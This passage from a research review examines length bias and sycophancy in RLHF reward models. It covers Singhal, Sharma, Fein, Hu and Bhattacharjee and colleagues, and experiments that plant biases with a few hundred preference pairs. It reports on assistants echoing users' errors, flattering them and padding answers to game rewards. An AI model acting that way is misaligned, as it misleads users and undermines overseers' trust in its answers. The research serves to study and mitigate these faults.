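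In their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is 1 when the answer has exactly the target length (156 tokens for WebGPT) and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. A panel of language-model judges compared the trained policy's answers with those of the policy before training. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the real reward model won 58%. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. Each rate comes from 500 prompts and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these differences are too small to show that either policy is better.

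Even if the judges like long answers, that can't fully explain why the policy trained on length alone won 56% of the time. Its answers averaged 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT policy, these averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so training must have improved the answers in some way besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive writing. Without that penalty, the win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

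If they are right, these judges did find somewhat longer answers better, so the experiment doesn't show that length is worthless. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no measurably better than a word count, which is more worrying.

The bias also depends on which quality the labels measure. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, probably because brief refusals are usually harmless.

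### Early attempts to remove it

Singhal and colleagues first tried to control length while training the policy. They tripled the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, subtracted a penalty for length, discarded overlong answers and rescaled the rewards. None of these methods worked on all three datasets. Answers were usually shorter than in the standard run but always longer than before training, and in several runs the score failed to rise. The best result was on WebGPT, where rescaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 and the judges liked the answers about as much. On RLCD, every policy that trained successfully lost to the standard one, with win rates of 41% to 44%.

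They also tried balancing the reward model's training data. They discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every size of length gap, then trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after balancing | Within-prompt correlation before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
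| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

Balancing the training data so that long and short answers won equally often was bound to lower accuracy somewhat, because longer answers still won more than half of the test pairs. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model did barely better than guessing, which suggests that the original had learned little except length. On Stack, the balanced model kept an accuracy of 61.9% and its scores had almost no correlation with length, so it must have learned something else about the answers. The policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than before training (148 tokens, down from 203) and still beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by 7 points and hardly reduced the correlation, so balanced data can still produce a reward model biased by length.

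Singhal and colleagues found only one change to the data that reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. They added pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even a rejected one, was preferred to a good answer to a different prompt. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. These pairs have nothing to do with length, but they may have helped by giving the reward model another easy feature to learn, namely whether the answer is on topic.

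### Current models can have the opposite bias

The preference for longer answers was still widespread in 2024. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) used ten common reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers that GPT-4 wrote to each of 805 prompts. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest.

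By 2026, some leading reward models no longer favoured longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which share a training procedure but start from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, an older model from the OpenAssistant project, is built on the DeBERTa network and scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, which is close to guessing. The other four score between 69.8% and 89.4%.

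Fein and colleagues used the length test described earlier, in which each reward model compares an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem with a concise correct solution and with a lengthened version of that correct solution. A language model attempted each problem in the GSM8K dataset 100 times, and they chose correct and incorrect solutions from these attempts. The same model wrote the lengthened versions. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

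| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Stretched correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, but it usually picks the correct solution when it is much longer than the incorrect one. On a benchmark made only of pairs where the correct solution is much longer, DeBERTa would outscore all four of the better models.

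The other four reward models instead penalise longer answers too heavily. The AllenAI model preferred the incorrect solution on 18.8% of problems when the correct one was concise, and on 43.8% when the correct one was padded. Padding may deserve a slightly lower score, but a reward model should still rank a padded correct solution above an incorrect one because it is more useful.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because it doesn't compare versions of one model trained with and without the curation. The rewriting may also have contributed, because a small language model wrote the stretched solutions. If it muddled some steps, a good reward model should have given those solutions lower scores.

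The result also covers only mathematics. On open-ended questions, the Skywork-trained models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version far more often than people did, and Reflection's reward model also favored longer answers. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cites evidence of a strong length bias in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

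### How one model can show both biases

Skywork-Llama-8B gives lower scores to lengthened solutions, but its scores correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2 (0.267). Fein and colleagues also measured within-prompt correlations on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to an assistant, using 64 answers to each prompt.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
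|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |

Pooling explains part of the discrepancy, because the RewardBench 2 figures include differences between prompts. Fein and colleagues computed both pooled and within-prompt correlations for the AlpacaEval answers. The mean absolute correlation over the five models was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

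But Skywork-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval is still positive, at 0.134. The remaining difference probably comes from what the extra words contain. A longer answer to a general request often covers more of what the user asked for. In the GSM8K test, the short solution was already complete, so the extra words were mostly padding. A reward model that rewards coverage and penalizes padding would produce both results. The correlation of 0.022 among ordinary GSM8K solutions fits this explanation, since it suggests that length has little effect on the model's scores in mathematics unless someone deliberately pads the solution. Confirming this would require padding answers to general requests without adding content, which is much harder than padding a math solution.

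A correlation of 0.134 is also much weaker than those from 2023. If scores and lengths roughly follow a bell curve and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 64 answers, that answer's score will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Its length will be about 0.3 standard deviations above average if the correlation is 0.134, compared with about 1.7 if it is 0.72, as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT.

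### Is it wrong to prefer longer answers?

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference for length is a mistake. Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They model an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers things like correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate using conditional entropy.

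Most of the paper's evidence concerns GPT-4 as a judge, comparing various answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Repeating the ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%.

In a study with 25 people from the tech industry, the human judges also preferred detailed answers, choosing them in 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones in only 10.8%. A reward model that ignored length and detail would often disagree with these judges.

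These results seem to conflict with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose annotators chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The likely reason is that the two studies produced their longer answers differently. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to cover all relevant aspects of the question, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked it to exaggerate the length of a finished answer. People who want a more complete answer can easily dislike one that has only been padded.

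GPT-4 favoured longer answers only up to a point. Hu and colleagues asked for answers in several length ranges and compared them with ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate was 20.7% for answers of about 146 words, rose to 71.2% at about 708 words, and fell to 67.0% at about 913 words.

The experiments show that these judges don't reward length when the extra text is obviously useless. The experiments are less informative about subtle padding, such as a point repeated in different words. Conditional entropy also rises with length in ordinary answers, so a high value doesn't prove that the information was worth reading. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a rambling answer of several hundred words, while people chose the shorter one.

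Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question, so removing the effect of length everywhere is also a mistake. They trained reward models on WebGPT in four ways: standard training, training on balanced data, Odin, and their own method, ALBM. Odin learns separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. ALBM keeps a length score but weights it according to the prompt.

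| Training method | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Policy's average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| Odin | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

Bu and colleagues say that balanced data and Odin overcorrect, because errors more than doubled on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. But a reward model that ignored length would make errors at about the same rate in both columns. By that measure, the model trained on balanced data favours short answers only slightly, while the standard model strongly favours long ones.

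The table also can't show whether people chose the longer answers because they were longer. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer answer won, even if it won because the shorter one was wrong. Their better evidence comes from Reddit, where the correlation between length and people's ratings differed between forums on topics such as cooking, academia and law. ALBM's reliance on length matched these differences more closely than the other methods' did.

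The trained policies provide some evidence that the balanced reward model overcorrects. Training with it cut the policy's average answer from 198 tokens to 125. The resulting policy lost 45% of comparisons with the policy trained using the standard reward model, won 25%, and tied the rest. However, GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that its judgments differed from people's especially on length. People might have judged the shorter answers less harshly.

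Correcting a reward model for length doesn't always make it less accurate. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. Their standard model built on Gemma2-9B was right on 80.9% of pairs where the longer answer was better and 47.6% where the shorter one was. After correction, the rates were 69.1% and 66.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. For a second model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. When the corrected models picked the best of eight answers, their choices were shorter, and GPT-4 preferred them slightly more often than the standard models' choices. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may have good reasons to prefer detail, and that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

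### The effect of length levels off

A correlation can be misleading because it summarizes the effect of length as a straight line. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network that could learn a curve of any shape to predict the reward model's score from length alone. Up to about 100 tokens, the predicted score rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that, the curve flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

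A length penalty can easily overcorrect when a reward model's bonus for length levels off. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points as an answer grows from 20 to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.025 points per token cancels that bonus, but it also lowers the score of a 500-token answer by 10 points relative to a 100-token one, even though the extra 400 tokens earned no bonus.

Where the curve bends probably depends on the data. Preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset are short, averaging 79 tokens according to Chang and colleagues, so a reward model trained on it sees relatively few long answers. The curve also pools all prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts get long answers. The effect doesn't always fade by 100 tokens. On GSM8K, stretching a solution from 171 to 477 words made DeBERTa far more likely to prefer it.

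## Do reward models favour answers that agree with the user?

A user's wrong opinion can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. In the most direct recent test, this happened on 24% to 63% of the questions that five public reward models had ranked correctly without the opinion. That test covers only factual questions, and researchers know much less about whether reward models also favour flattery, comfort or moral approval.

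### The 2023 study of Claude 2's reward model

By 2023, researchers had seen AI assistants echo users' opinions, mostly in artificial tests, and some suspected that human feedback was the cause. Sharma, Tong and colleagues investigated this at Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), with the reward model used to train the company's assistant, Claude 2.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first examines five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it (feedback sycophancy). They changed factual answers to fit a user's tentative guess (answer sycophancy). When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they repeated the mistake, even though they could identify the real poet when asked (mimicry sycophancy).

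To find out whether preference labels reward such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. For each feature, φ is +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. They then fitted this formula to people's choices:

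P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores. Each weight α measures how much one feature matters when the others are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%).

A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, so an answer ahead on one of the strongest features and level on the rest would be preferred about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Each effect is small, but an answer ahead on four features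 of that strength would be preferred 72% of the time.

The regression shows that the labels favour agreement with the user, but not that they favour agreement with the user's errors. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a good answer often respects the user's preferences. Truthfulness was a separate feature, so accuracy, as far as GPT-4 could judge it, doesn't fully explain the effect of agreement. But no feature measured length directly, and the closest were conciseness, informativeness and rigour.

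### 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model itself on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored three kinds of answer: a sycophantic one that argued for the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation.

It preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction 95% of the time, but the two answers differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. The bare corrections were single lines such as "I don't think that's right", while the sycophantic answers were persuasive paragraphs. To get each paragraph, the researchers told a language model to deceive the reader subtly, generated 4,096 attempts, and kept the one that scored highest under the reward model used to train that language model. A reward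 model that favoured detail would also choose the paragraph, even with no bias toward agreement.

Comparing the sycophantic answers with explained corrections was fairer, and the reward model usually preferred the corrections, though at the hardest of eight difficulty levels it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers still had an advantage in this comparison, because they were selected from thousands of attempts and the paper describes no similar selection for the corrections.

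The difficulty levels also make the 45% harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true, and they warn that some may in fact be true. Any true ones would tend to fall in the hardest group, which includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. Agreeing with the user on those items might be reasonable.

For each pair, five crowd-workers also compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. Their errors suggest that well-argued falsehoods persuaded them. A reward model trained on such labels could side with mistaken users because it had learned to favour persuasive writing,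 without having learned to favour agreement itself.

### Optimising the score had mixed effects

Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy fell as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that the reward model does not generally favour sycophancy.

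In a second version of the experiment, each conversation was preceded by a short exchange in which the user asked for honest answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers, so its scores could evidently separate honest answers from sycophantic ones more sharply than they did by default.

Another test used a policy instructed to argue for the misconceptions, which wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, still ended up with a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 75% for Claude 2's reward model. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model's top-ranked answer didn't refute the user's claim, even though at least one other answer did. The test is severe because a handful of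 truthful answers may have had to outscore the best of several thousand others.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy rose while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model. In an earlier training run with a different reward model, feedback sycophancy and answer sycophancy rose, but mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

Mimicry therefore fell under best-of-N and rose under reinforcement learning, even though both used the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues don't establish why. The two experiments started from different policies, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of training prompts, so habits rewarded on those prompts may have carried over to the poems. Best-of-N can also choose only among answers the starting policy already writes, while training can produce new ones.

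The Claude 2 policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was present before preference training. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it away, and this one didn't. This criticism of the reward model is much weaker than the 95% figure alone suggests.

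### Current reward models and a mistaken user

In the misconception test, the answer that agreed with the user was also a polished argument, so the test did not separate agreement from persuasiveness. Fein and colleagues removed the argument by using multiple-choice questions with plain answers. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks). After each question, the user adds "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options, and the reward model scores answers of the form "The answer is" followed by an option.

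This test used the same five reward models as the length test. For each model, it included only the questions whose answers the model ranked correctly when the user made no suggestion.

| Reward model | Regressive agreement (user suggests a wrong answer) | Progressive agreement (user suggests the right answer) | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 26.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79.8% |
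| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 85.4% |

The ideal is 0% regressive and 100% progressive agreement. A reward model that ignored the user's view would achieve both, because it ranks the answers to all of these questions correctly when no view is given. A model that contradicted every user would get 0% on both, so it would look perfect if only the regressive rate were reported.

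The progressive rate also helps distinguish deference from instability. DeBERTa switched away from the right answer on about 40% of questions after the user had endorsed that answer. Deference can't explain this, so DeBERTa's rankings must change easily when any sentence is added, and some of its 63% regressive rate probably has the same cause. The AllenAI model almost never switched away from a right answer that the user endorsed, but it switched away from the right answer on 58% of questions when the user suggested a wrong one, which looks like real deference. Skywork-Llama-8B is also built on Llama-3.1-8B and had about half the AllenAI model's regressive rate, so the underlying language model doesn't determine the size of the bias.

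A benchmark score does not reveal this bias either. The AllenAI model scores 10 points higher than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on RewardBench 2, but it more often favours answers that agree with a mistaken user.

Small differences between the models mean little, because each model is tested only on the questions it initially gets right. A stronger model is therefore tested on more of the hard questions, where the correct answer may lead by only a small margin that a suggestion can easily overturn. The regressive rate also varies by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 11.7% on PlausibleQA and 51.0% on mathematics.

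Four of the five models did worst on mathematics. The format may be partly responsible, since a one-line answer has no working for the reward model to check. A full solution might hold up better against a wrong suggestion. However, when Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score sampled responses, for many prompts the responses that endorsed the user's error scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

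### When the user knows better

Fein and colleagues left out the questions that a reward model got wrong by itself, on the grounds that following the user is reasonable when you don't know the answer. They report these questions separately, and here ignoring the user does have a cost. On MMLU, the largest of the four datasets, the results were:

| Reward model | Right ranking lost after a wrong suggestion | Wrong ranking corrected after a right suggestion |
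|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 55.3% | 27.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 50.0% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 23.9% | 43.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 21.9% | 45.2% |

A reward model that ignored the user would have 0% in both columns, the best possible result in the first and the worst in the second. The AllenAI model often follows the user, both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. Whether that helps overall depends on how often users are right about things the model gets wrong. But the two rates don't have to rise together. Skywork-Qwen-8B was misled less often and corrected more often than its smaller relative. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures the same two abilities in assistants, resisting wrong suggestions and accepting right ones.

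The bias is hard to remove from a finished reward model because useful and harmful agreement overlap. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal state over answers that agreed with a suggestion, and separately over answers that disagreed. They took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents agreement, and removed it from the internal state just before the model turns that state into a score. The same technique had narrowed the length gap in all five models.

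For agreement, it often weakened the effect of users' right suggestions as well as their wrong ones. On BigBench, wrong suggestions overturned Skywork-Qwen-8B's right rankings 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%, but right suggestions corrected its wrong rankings only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. A developer might accept that trade, since the model's judgement became more independent of the user. On mathematics, however, wrong suggestions misled the AllenAI model more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%), and right ones helped it far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

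### Flattery, comfort and moral approval

All of these tests concern factual errors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats echoing a user's false claim and praising the user as separate behaviours, and results from assistants suggest that a test for one can easily miss the other. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to moral questions, but in only 1.3% of its responses on economics and 0.3% on chemistry, so a test built from academic questions would hardly ever elicit it.

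*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the gap. It tested language models on posts by people who were at fault in a conflict. Training the models to be empathetic raised their endorsement of these people by 0.06 to 0.25. On the tests of factual agreement from Sharma and colleagues, the trained Qwen models' scores changed by at most about 0.04, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen almost no change. Endorsement rose less in empathetic models that other teams had released. It rose by 0.03 to 0.06 in one, depending on the judge, and by little or nothing in another.

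The most detailed work on this wider kind of sycophancy is *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants. It defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, and labels answers for validation (affirming the user's feelings), indirectness (offering vague suggestions where clear advice would help) and framing (accepting the user's premise without question). It also measures moral sycophancy by presenting the same conflict from each party's side. On average, assistants told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. In a related study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), assistants cleared the user in 51% of cases where an online community had blamed the user.

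Cheng and colleagues also found that, by their measures, GPT-4o was highly sycophantic and Gemini was the least sycophantic. An earlier comparison that used factual questions found the reverse. A reward model's regressive agreement rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how it scores answers to users who want reassurance.

Their most relevant result for reward models concerns preference data. GPT-4o labelled the preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and those in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

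| Feature | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect, but only by 1 to 6 percentage points, and framing made no significant difference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy. That conclusion is stronger than the table supports, because the comparison doesn't control for other differences between the answers. Length is an obvious concern, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that length and sycophancy are linked in language models' answers.

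It is also unclear whether the validation label identifies a fault. A reply can be kind to someone and still tell them they behaved badly. When *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* checked replies of this sort from Qwen-family models, the ELEPHANT scorer marked 73% to 92% of them as validating. *FIGS* (2026) makes the same objection and tested replies written to be as cold as possible. These passed ELEPHANT's measures, but most failed a separate check for appropriate validation. Reward models' preference for validating answers may therefore partly be a preference for kindness, which they ought to have. Training a reward model to avoid everything ELEPHANT flags could make it favour cold replies.

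Whether people's choices reward misplaced moral support depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. When a moral or interpersonal claim was graded invalid, people in Chatbot Arena still preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points.

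These results describe only the labels, and a reward model can exaggerate patterns in its labels, as the one trained on WebGPT did with length. A reward model could also exaggerate the small lead that validating answers have in the labels, or fail to learn it at all. The direct evidence on flattery is reassuring but narrow, since the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose agreeable wording slightly less often than people did.

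ELEPHANT's paired stories could provide a direct test of moral endorsement. For each telling of a conflict, the reward model would score two answers matched for length and tone, one that clears the narrator and one that blames them. If the clearing answer scores higher in both tellings, the reward model may favour the user, or it may favour lenient answers in general. Telling the same story in the third person would help to separate these explanations. If the lenient answer then loses its lead, the reward model is favouring the user, but if the lead stays the same, it favours lenient answers whether or not the user is the one at fault.

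## Where do these biases come from, and how does training amplify them?

A reward model can pick up either bias from its preference data, whether people or language models supplied the labels. Optimisation then makes the policy do more of whatever the reward model scores highly, and a formula gives the size of the increase for an idealised version of training. But much of the policy's tendency to agree with users is present before preference training begins, so the labels can't be its only cause.

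### What the labels favour

Longer answers tend to win somewhat more than half of the comparisons in preference data, which can be enough to give a reward model a length bias. Labels that favour agreement are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues' regression on 15,000 pairs could not separate agreement with users' correct beliefs from agreement with their errors.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two cases in three human preference datasets. They used a language model to give each user's claim a label, such as valid, contested or invalid, and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On a check set of 299 answers, the model matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage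 points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
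| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, so the overall pressure toward agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this pressure is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF fairly well, where the gap favoring agreement is about 15 points for valid claims and 3 for invalid moral ones, but it fits Chatbot Arena poorly, where invalid moral claims have the largest gap in the table. The gap also grew with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

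Labels that reward agreement with valid claims can still teach a reward model to favor agreement in general. If most users in a dataset are right, "agree with the user" fits most of the labels and is easier to learn than "agree when the user is right", which requires knowing the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar possibility, but they audited the labels without training a reward model on them. The gaps are also raw counts, so the length or tone of the more agreeable answers could explain part of each gap.

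### A few hundred pairs can plant a bias

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that pressure toward a bias can be harmful even when it is confined to a small part of the data, at least for formatting. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer used bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same answer without that formatting, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

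| Planted pairs, as a share of the original data | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Each rate comes from 200 test pairs, so differences of a few points could be noise. The jumps from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists and from 66.0% to 88.0% for bold are too large to be noise.

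The experiment's design favored the planted pairs. They were the only examples of the format in the data, so no other pairs contradicted them, and the answers in each pair differed only in format. In ordinary data, where some answers with lists are rejected and the answers in every pair differ in many ways, 500 pairs would probably have less effect. Length and agreement also differ from format in kind. A developer can delete every list from a dataset but can't remove length, because every answer has one.

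### AI labels can carry the same bias

Feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, rather than on human annotators, might avoid inheriting people's biases. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach, but two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) broke the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored behaviours. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each ranked candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, and scored the same answers on 89 of the behaviours. A reward model that is a weighted sum of those scores then learned to predict each model's rankings, so anyone can see from the weights what the rankings reward.

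The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The grader scored it by comparing an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion and checking whether the substance had changed. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the result depends on which model does the labelling. The weight is also a little hard to interpret, because the reward sums 89 related scores and the weight measures what sycophancy adds when the other 88 are held equal. Even so, telling a labeller not to reward a behaviour doesn't guarantee that its labels won't reward it.

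A developer can see the wrong sign in this kind of reward and change it. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty on sycophancy, used the new reward to pick the best answer to each prompt from a fixed pool, and trained the models to imitate those answers. To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training.

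They also tried a more general safeguard, a sign constraint. When fitting the reward, they allowed only zero or positive weights on desirable behaviours and only zero or negative weights on undesirable ones. The labels still determine how much each behaviour counts but can't reverse its direction. The constrained rewards gave qualitatively similar results. But the constraint covers only behaviours on the list, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimisation may shift toward something the list omits. Because they chose answers from fixed pools, their experiments don't show what a policy would learn to do under reinforcement learning.

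In the same study, Gaebler and colleagues flipped a growing share of labels to favour gender-stereotyped job recommendations. As the share grew, policies trained with ordinary neural reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations for both jobs and films, even though the flipped labels concerned only jobs. Policies trained with the weighted-sum rewards changed little.

Written instructions can also introduce agreement bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, using a prompt that never mentioned sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, once with its rubric and once with a rubric favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models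 trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral rubric.

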